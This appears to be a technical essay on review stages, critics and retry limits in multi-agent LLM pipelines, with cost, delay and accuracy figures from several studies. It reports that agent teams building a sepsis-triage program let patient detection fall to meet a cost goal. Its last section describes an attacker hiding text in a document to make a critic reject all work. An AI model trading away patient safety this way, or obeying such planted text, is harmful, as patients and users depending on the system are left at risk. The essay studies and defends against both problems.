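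The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates from the text agents produced during their runs. Kim and colleagues say they measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. This is hard to interpret for independent agents, which do not coordinate and took only 58% more turns than a single agent. Each design also has one value for all benchmarks, so the figures can't show whether errors spread more in finance than in planning. In the study's statistical analysis, error amplification had no significant effect on success by itself.

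A breakdown by type of error gives better evidence that central checking does something:

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out established information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Accumulating numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |

Omissions fell the most and numerical errors the least. An orchestrator can detect omissions by comparing several reports. Central coordination also introduced a new kind of error, such as a misread message or a conflict over which agent does what, at a rate of 1.8%, compared with 12.4% in the hybrid design.

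### An orchestrator is a poor stand-in for a critic

None of the five designs has a separate critic with a veto, so the study doesn't test a stage gate directly. Central coordination comes closest, because the sub-agents' work must pass through the orchestrator. But the orchestrator also divides the task, so when it checks the results it is partly checking its own plan. If it gave two sub-agents incompatible instructions, it may not detect the conflict in their results.

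The orchestrator must also produce an answer. It can ask for more work during its five rounds, but Kim and colleagues do not describe a way for it to withhold the result if the work is still poor. A stage gate can stop the run in that case or escalate it to a person.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) treats the verifier, or critic, and the orchestrator as separate designs. Anthropic warns that details often get lost when findings pass through an orchestrator several times, and that a verifier told only to check whether work is "good" will approve almost anything. Replacing an orchestrator with a critic therefore wouldn't help without clear criteria.

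A smaller test by Kim and colleagues suggests that the orchestrator's judgement wasn't the main source of success. They combined a strong and a weak model from the same company on the web research tasks:

| Company | Strong orchestrator, weak sub-agents | Weak orchestrator, strong sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

All three pairs did slightly better when the stronger model did the research. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but if checking had determined the results, the pairs should have done better with the stronger model as orchestrator. The Isotopes system, by contrast, runs its critics on the more capable models.

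### How firm is the 45% threshold?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents starts to do harm once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, and Rajasekaran similarly reported that a stronger version of Claude made the evaluator unnecessary for many builds.

The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all the results. One term gives the effect of adding agents (0.040), and another gives the change in that effect as the single agent's score rises (−0.236). The two cancel when the score is 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17 in the equation's standardised units, which the researchers convert to a score of roughly 45%.

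Both numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second is statistically significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not when the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105) or when it corrects for testing 19 terms at once (p = 0.084).

Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the threshold their most robust finding. The term that passes both of those tests is the single agent's score on its own, and its effect is positive. Other designs therefore also tend to do well where a single agent does well, but this doesn't show that adding agents helps less there.

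The raw scores are also mixed. The single agent scored 32% to 35% on three benchmarks, low enough that the rule would predict a benefit from more agents. Central coordination raised the score by 81% in finance, left it unchanged in web research and cut it by 19% on command-line tasks. On office tasks, where the single agent already scored 63%, peer debate still helped slightly.

The rule fit the two software benchmarks better, holding for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On software repair, for example, central coordination raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5% to 35% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 75% to 70%. With 20 tasks per combination, though, chance could explain part of this pattern, because a lucky run by the single agent can push its score over 45% and also make the other designs look worse by comparison.

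The full regression, which has 20 parameters, explains 37.3% of the variation in held-out results. A four-parameter version based on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

The full equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-back cases from the same benchmarks, compared with 20% for a random choice. It failed on three newer models doing web research, where it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but that design was best for none. A team choosing between designs would probably learn more from running each on a sample of its own tasks than from comparing its single agent's score with 45%.

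### When every part has a reviewer but nobody owns the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested binding reviews, which Kim and colleagues did not. It studied whether teams of agents give safety as much weight as a single agent does. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

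The agents could not meet both the detection goal and the cost goal, so they had to choose which one to miss. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, so the average cost is at least $1,445 per patient.

A manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model, usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the percentage of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with the two weaker models. In a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

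Srinivasan and colleagues then put a stage gate on each coder's part of the program. They tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. They repeated all three with instructions to test the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap in either task.

Making one agent responsible worked better. The manager appointed one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file. In another version, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

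| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the document and the lead together was the most reliable. The lead alone made a large difference in the sepsis task, but its gain in the news task could be due to chance. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

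The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. A language model read the records of the sepsis runs and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen it miss patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents did. When the analysis controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4.

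In the news task, the same adjustment reduced the advantage only from 12.4 points to 10.4, so something else must explain most of that gap. The sepsis result doesn't prove causation either, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them.

The gates may have failed because each one covered a single coder's part, while the missed patients became visible only when all the parts ran together. Afoud and Wu's pilot had a similar problem when one step passed a person's name to another that needed a place. Reviewers with safety instructions were supposed to consider the whole system, but they could send back only the part they were reviewing. The safety lead could fix the fault wherever it was.

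The experiment had no gate on the finished program. A deterministic check could have run the program on the labelled training records and blocked delivery if the program caught fewer than 95% of the sepsis cases. That requirement would then have taken priority over the cost target, and the team could not have finished until someone dealt with the missed patients.

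## Calculating when review is worth its price and its delay

Whether a stage gate is worth adding depends on how many errors it removes, how much harm those errors would do, how much the extra calls cost, and how much delay they add. A team can estimate most of this from a trial on examples with known answers.

### Retrying until the critic approves

Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, r the critic's recall and f its false rejection rate. The critic approves a draft if the draft is right and escapes a false rejection, or if it is wrong and the critic misses the error. The chance of approval on each attempt is therefore:

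a = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − r)

Suppose each retry is a fresh draft with the same chance of being right, and the critic judges each draft independently. The average number of attempts is then 1/a, and the share of approved work that is wrong is:

p(1 − r) / a

Under these assumptions, extra retries produce approved answers for more tasks, but they don't make an approval more trustworthy. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the chance of getting an approved answer within N attempts as 1 − (1 − a)^N.

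The table applies these formulas to Tanveer's olympiad problems, where the producer got 48% of its first answers wrong:

| | gpt-oss-20b as critic | Self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval per attempt | 72% | 41% |
| Average attempts until approval | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Tasks with an approved answer after three attempts | 98% | 79% |
| Predicted errors among approved answers | 29% | 17% |
| Measured errors among final answers | 36% | 42% |

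Self-review comes out ahead in the formula, but gpt-oss-20b did better in the experiment, mainly because Tanveer allowed one revision and delivered it without a second review. Self-review was the stricter critic, so more unreviewed revisions reached the final results. It sent back 59 answers, and 35 of the revisions were wrong. With gpt-oss-20b as the critic, the producer revised 28 answers and got 15 wrong.

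A revision also differs from a fresh draft because the producer has its old answer in its context and the problems sent back are harder than average. The formula assumes that 52% of new attempts are right, but after self-review the producer repaired only 22% of the wrong answers that the critic had rejected.

If each critic had also judged the revisions, with the same error rates as before, the critics would have ranked as predicted. About 20% of the answers approved over the two rounds would have been wrong with self-review, against 30% with gpt-oss-20b. However, self-review would have left about 38 of the 100 problems without an approved answer, compared with 9 for gpt-oss-20b. The real number of problems left without one would probably be higher, because a critic that has rejected a right answer once is likely to reject it again.

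### Why later approvals deserve less trust

Real tasks also vary in difficulty, which makes retries less useful than the formula suggests. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

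Variation in difficulty also affects how far a user can trust an approval. Take Huang's invented mix of tasks, in which the producer succeeds 90% of the time on the easy half and 10% of the time on the hard half. Add a critic with 75% recall and a 10% false rejection rate:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an approved answer | Wrong among all approved | Wrong among those approved in the last round |
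|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 75% | 27% | 45% |
| 3 | 84% | 31% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 37% | – |

The critic is equally accurate in every round, but later rounds consist mainly of hard tasks, for which most of the producer's drafts are wrong. As a result, most approved answers are wrong by the third round.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real programming tasks. They let models write new programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. When errors were harmful enough,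 it was best not to try. The models are now old, but the reasoning applies to any critic that sometimes approves wrong work.

### The break-even loss

Review pays for itself when it prevents more loss than it costs:

loss from one error > added cost per task / fall in the error rate

With gpt-oss-20b as critic, Tanveer's pipeline used 2,844 extra tokens per problem and reduced the share of wrong answers by 12 percentage points. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the review adds 1.4 cents per problem. Ignoring delay, review would therefore be worthwhile if a wrong answer costs the user more than about 12 cents (1.4 cents divided by 0.12).

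The break-even loss depends heavily on how much review lowers the error rate, which is hard to measure precisely with 100 problems. If the true reduction were 6 percentage points, the break-even loss would double to 24 cents, which is still tiny compared with the cost of a wrong figure in a company's accounts.

The fall in the error rate is the number of repairs minus the number of damaged answers, divided by the number of tasks. If damage exceeds repairs, review makes things worse at any price. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) show that a critic's own test score doesn't reveal which case applies. Two models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. They then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right, and the reviewer's answer became the final one:

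| Reviewer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Haiku 4.5 repaired slightly more answers, but fewer answers were correct after its review than without review. A team choosing its critic by test score would have had no reason to prefer either model.

Bui and Mai also show how to compare reviewers without checking every answer. When two procedures give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements need checking. In a set of 48 reports on electricity demand, two procedures disagreed on only five, and checking those five proved that they were equally accurate overall. Checking all 48 revealed that each was right on only eight. Checking the disagreements is therefore enough to choose between two critics, but not to determine whether either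 is good enough to use.

### When rejected work goes to a person

If a gate sends rejected work to a person, the calculation has to include the cost of that person's time. Tanveer's first-round verdicts give these counts for 100 problems:

| Design | Wrong answers delivered | Cases for a person |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 48 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b as gate | 21 | 28 |
| Self-review as gate | 7 | 59 |
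| A person handles everything | 0 | 100 |

This calculation assumes that the person is always right and ignores the small cost of the tokens. Adding review by gpt-oss-20b prevents 27 errors and creates 28 cases, so it is worthwhile once an error costs slightly more than a case. Switching from gpt-oss-20b to self-review prevents 14 more errors but creates 31 more cases, so it is worthwhile when an error costs more than 2.2 times as much as a case. Above about 5.9 times, having a person do all the work is cheapest.

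If handling a case costs $10, for example, gpt-oss-20b is the best choice when an error costs between about $10 and $22, and self-review is best between $22 and $59. Self-review makes more false rejections, so it is worth using only when errors are expensive enough to justify the extra human work.

### Adding the cost of delay

Waiting can cost much more than tokens. Suppose review adds 30 seconds and the user, whose time costs $60 an hour, does nothing but wait. The delay costs 50 cents per problem, 35 times as much as the tokens in the olympiad example, and raises the break-even loss from 12 cents to about $4.30. If the user works on something else in the meantime, or the job runs overnight, the delay may cost almost nothing.

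How much delay a gate adds depends on the order of the work. Stages that wait for each other add up, so a 20-second draft followed by a 10-second review takes 30 seconds. A rejection starts another round. If every round takes the same time, the average total is 30 seconds divided by the chance of approval:

| | No review | 72% approved per round | 41% approved per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 20 seconds | 42 seconds | 73 seconds |
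| Time by which 95% of tasks finish | 20 seconds | 90 seconds | 180 seconds |

Response times in the slowest cases grow faster than the average. A service with a one-minute response target could meet it on average while many users still wait longer. Retries in the Isotopes system also had a long tail.

Running critics in parallel reduces the wait to the time taken by the slowest one. Three critics that take 5, 8 and 12 seconds need 25 seconds one after another but only 12 seconds in parallel. A stall in any critic still delays the result, and if each has an independent 5% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one of the three stalls is 14%. Parallel critics can also use more tokens, because they all run even when the first verdict would have been enough to reject the draft.

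A gate on the whole answer also prevents streaming, in which a chatbot shows its words as the model produces them. Without a gate, a user might start reading after one second and have the full answer after 20. With a 10-second review, the full answer arrives only 10 seconds later, but the user sees nothing for the first 30. A pipeline could release each section as soon as it passes, but the user would then see early sections before the critic could compare them with later ones.

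### A recommender that got worse with a critic

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025) measured cost, delay and quality together in *The Future is Agentic*. The task was to rank ten products for a shopper based on their past purchases. One of the ten was the product the shopper bought next, and the score is higher the closer that product is to the top of the list. The maximum score is 1, and a random order scores 0.454.

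All the designs used the same model, GPT-5 mini. One group of 400 shoppers was a random sample, and another 400 had unusually varied purchases. The costs and delays in the table are for the random sample:

| Design | Score, random sample | Score, varied purchases | Cost per request | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 0.720 | 0.632 | $0.0022 | 15 seconds |
| Ranker and critic | 0.692 | 0.625 | $0.0083 | 55 seconds |
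| Debate between two agents | 0.721 | 0.635 | $0.0093 | 63 seconds |
| Planner, three parallel rankers and an arbitrator | 0.716 | 0.647 | $0.0112 | 38 seconds |

On the random sample, the critic lowered the score and made each request cost 3.8 times as much and take 3.8 times as long. The debate cost even more and brought almost no gain. Because the critic made the ranking worse, it has no break-even loss here and would not be worthwhile at any price.

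Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo suggest that the critic introduced errors because it had no outside evidence to check the ranking against. This is plausible, since the critic had no better way than the ranker to predict what a shopper would buy next. The ranker also revised its list after every critique, so the critic could not approve a good ranking and leave it unchanged.

Shoppers with varied purchases benefited a little from three separate rankings and an arbitrator, at about five times the cost. That design made five calls but was faster than the critic design, which made three, because its three rankers ran in parallel, which saved time but not money.

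### Planner, executor and critic pipelines

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested a planner, an executor and a critic on multiple-choice questions. The planner proposed an answer, the executor worked from it, and the critic's answer replaced theirs. The critic could therefore revise an answer but not block it, like the reviewer in Microsoft's Critique.

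The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained little when it filled all three roles:

| Questions | Gemini alone | Gemini in all three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised exams (263) | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| Programming (127) | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Logic (283) | 84.5% | 85.2% |

The gains are three exam questions and two logic questions, which could easily be chance. Barrak reports that the pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models. Gemini alone cost about 1.1 cents per exam question, so each additional correct answer would cost roughly $1 to $2. If the gain is real, that is cheap for an important decision.

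Barrak also describes the pipelines as roughly 8 to 10 times slower, with the median time rising from about 2 seconds to between 20 and 25 seconds. This seems to compare heavy pipelines with light models. Gemini alone took 11 to 15 seconds, so a team already using it would wait at most about twice as long.

GPT-4o, a weaker model, gained far more: it got 43.7% of the exam questions right alone and 77.2% when it filled all three roles. Review explains only part of this gain, because the answers GPT-4o proposed as planner were already right 59.5% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came before the executor or critic did anything, perhaps because the planner's instructions made the model reason more.

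The critics' effects also varied by model. GPT-4o repaired an earlier error in 5.2% of cases and damaged a correct answer in 0.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 3.0% and 1.9%, so the damage offset well over half of the repairs.

### Spending the same computation on more attempts

A pipeline could use the critic's tokens to generate extra drafts instead, then take a majority vote. This works only when the system can check whether two answers are the same.

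*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared critic review with majority voting using the same amount of computation for each. The critics wrote out a check of each solution before giving a verdict, often several times. On mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the critic needed eight times as much computation to match majority voting. With 128 times as much, it did 3.8% better than the best result from voting.

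The reason is mostly the cost of repeated checks. Each check could be twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks could cost as much as 65 unchecked solutions. Critics became worthwhile only at budgets where further votes had stopped helping, and they helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong.

A more recent comparison found no clear winner. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites a solution as separate steps, has model critics judge each step, and gives no answer if the steps fail. They compared it with eight votes, which used about the same number of output tokens, on 100 science questions. The voting system answered only when enough of the votes agreed:

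| | Critics for each step | Eight votes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 35% | 35% |
| Answers that were right | 87.6% | 82.9% |

The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment can't show which method is better. The system used about 146,000 output tokens for every right answer it delivered. Voting with 30 votes answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right. It used 57% more tokens in total than the critics did.

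Some of the critics' budget produced no verdicts. In a separate run of 100 problems, 88 finished without a technical error, but in 52 of those the system failed to turn the solution into valid steps, so no critic judged it. An operator who counted these 52 cases as rejections would overestimate how many errors the critics had found and might try to fix the wrong component.

### When checking beats voting

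Voting does much less for long reports and spreadsheets. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 attempt long office tasks ten times each. Their system, *VeriHarness*, uses the same model to investigate the ten results. One agent checks the points on which they differ against the source files, and another looks for mistakes in the points they share. The table shows the average gain over a single attempt, in percentage points:

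| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Choosing a result after checking the files | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Checking the files, then revising the result | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Agreement among attempts was a poor guide to accuracy. In one set of professional tasks, 34% of the values that all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on were wrong. Checking the files provided evidence that another vote could not. This checking helped mainly where the attempts disagreed, raising scores by 6.1 points there and by only 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer.

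Choosing among ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, not counting the attempts themselves. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost around $40 per task. For a team that would otherwise make one attempt, most of the added cost comes from the extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not test the cheaper option of checking and revising a single attempt.

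Repeated checks of the same draft also soon stop helping. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) combined up to 64 verdicts on each mathematical proof. With false rejections limited to 5%, one model's recall fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems when the number of verdicts rose from 16 to 64, and stayed at 35.6% on another.

Iyengar shows that extra verdicts can favour wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of eight model critics. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the approval rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. Wrong answers gained proportionally more, so the extra calls did not help. On science questions, however, nine verdicts raised the share of problems solved by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of drafts.

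No fixed division between drafts and checks worked in all of Iyengar's tests. Each rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test, and the heaviest checking was never the best choice. A plan based on a small labelled trial came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every test. The trial has to use the same producer as the real system, because the critic's error rates can change when the producer does.

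### Lowering the cost of review

Running deterministic checks before model critics saves money, and so does ordering the model critics well. When several can each veto a draft, a useful rule is to start with the one that costs least per rejection. Suppose one critic costs 1 cent and rejects 10% of drafts, while another costs 2 cents and independently rejects 40%. Running the cheaper critic first costs an average of 2.8 cents per draft, while running the more expensive one first costs 2.6 cents because it more often makes the other review unnecessary.

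Reusing text can save even more, because many providers charge less for input that a model has recently processed. In VeriHarness, 86% to 91% of the input qualified for this discount because the agents kept working on the same files. At full price, choosing a result would have cost $5.40 with Gemini and $13.06 with Claude, in each case over three times the discounted cost.

A smaller critic lowers the price of each review but can raise the total cost. On average, an approved answer costs the combined price of one draft and one review, divided by the approval rate. If a draft costs 5 cents and a review 1 cent, a 72% approval rate gives 8.3 cents per approved answer. If a free critic wrongly rejects more drafts and lowers the approval rate to 50%, an approved answer costs 10 cents because the producer has to write more drafts. A critic that approves nearly everything, like Llama-3.1-8B in Tanveer's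 experiment, triggers few retries but also prevents few errors.

Reviewing only the tasks where an error would be expensive saves the most when there are few of them. At the break-even loss of 12 cents, a team should review a task where an error would cost $50 and skip one where it would cost 5 cents. If one task in ten is a $50 task, skipping the rest cuts the review cost by 90%. But missing one $50 error would cancel the savings from skipping about 3,500 reviews at 1.4 cents each.

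Disagreement among critics can also show where another review would be useful. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven model critics voted on whether programs were correct, and an additional verifier could replace one of the votes. Calling the verifier only when a single vote decided the result took 16.2% of the calls and gave the same 84.3% accuracy as calling it every time. The accuracies had to match because replacing one vote can't change a result with a wider margin. But the verifier alone was right 87.6% of the time, so using it without the panel would have been simpler and more accurate.

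Even when review is selective, a critic shouldn't reject work unless the pipeline has a fallback. On real software repairs, Iyengar found that using a model critic to filter a single attempt cut the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected correct repairs and the agent couldn't try again. When several attempts are allowed, a pipeline can save money by stopping as soon as the critic approves one. In a test on programming problems, this used 5% to 25% less of the budget with almost the same success rate.

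### Retry caps and hostile requests

Limiting retries controls cost and the share of wrong approvals, which grows in later rounds. With three attempts allowed, about 2% of tasks end without an approved answer if the approval rate is 72%, compared with about 21% if it is 41%. At the lower rate, the pipeline needs a cheap way to handle these tasks, such as a clear refusal or a person with time to help.

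The limit also stops an attacker from running up the bill indefinitely. An attacker could ask for something that no draft can satisfy, or hide text in a document that makes the critic reject everything. Without a limit, the system could keep retrying such a request forever. With three attempts at 6 cents each, the request costs at most 18 cents, about double the average of about 8 cents for an ordinary request at the 72% approval rate. This maximum holds only if the system also limits the length of each draft and review.

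Retry limits at several levels can multiply. If a plan has five steps, each step allows three attempts, and the pipeline can replace the plan twice, one request can trigger 45 drafts and 45 reviews. A single budget for the whole request prevents this. It should count tokens or money as well as attempts, since a retry on a stronger model costs more than the first draft. A budget for each customer is also necessary, because a limit on each request doesn't stop someone from sending thousands of requests.
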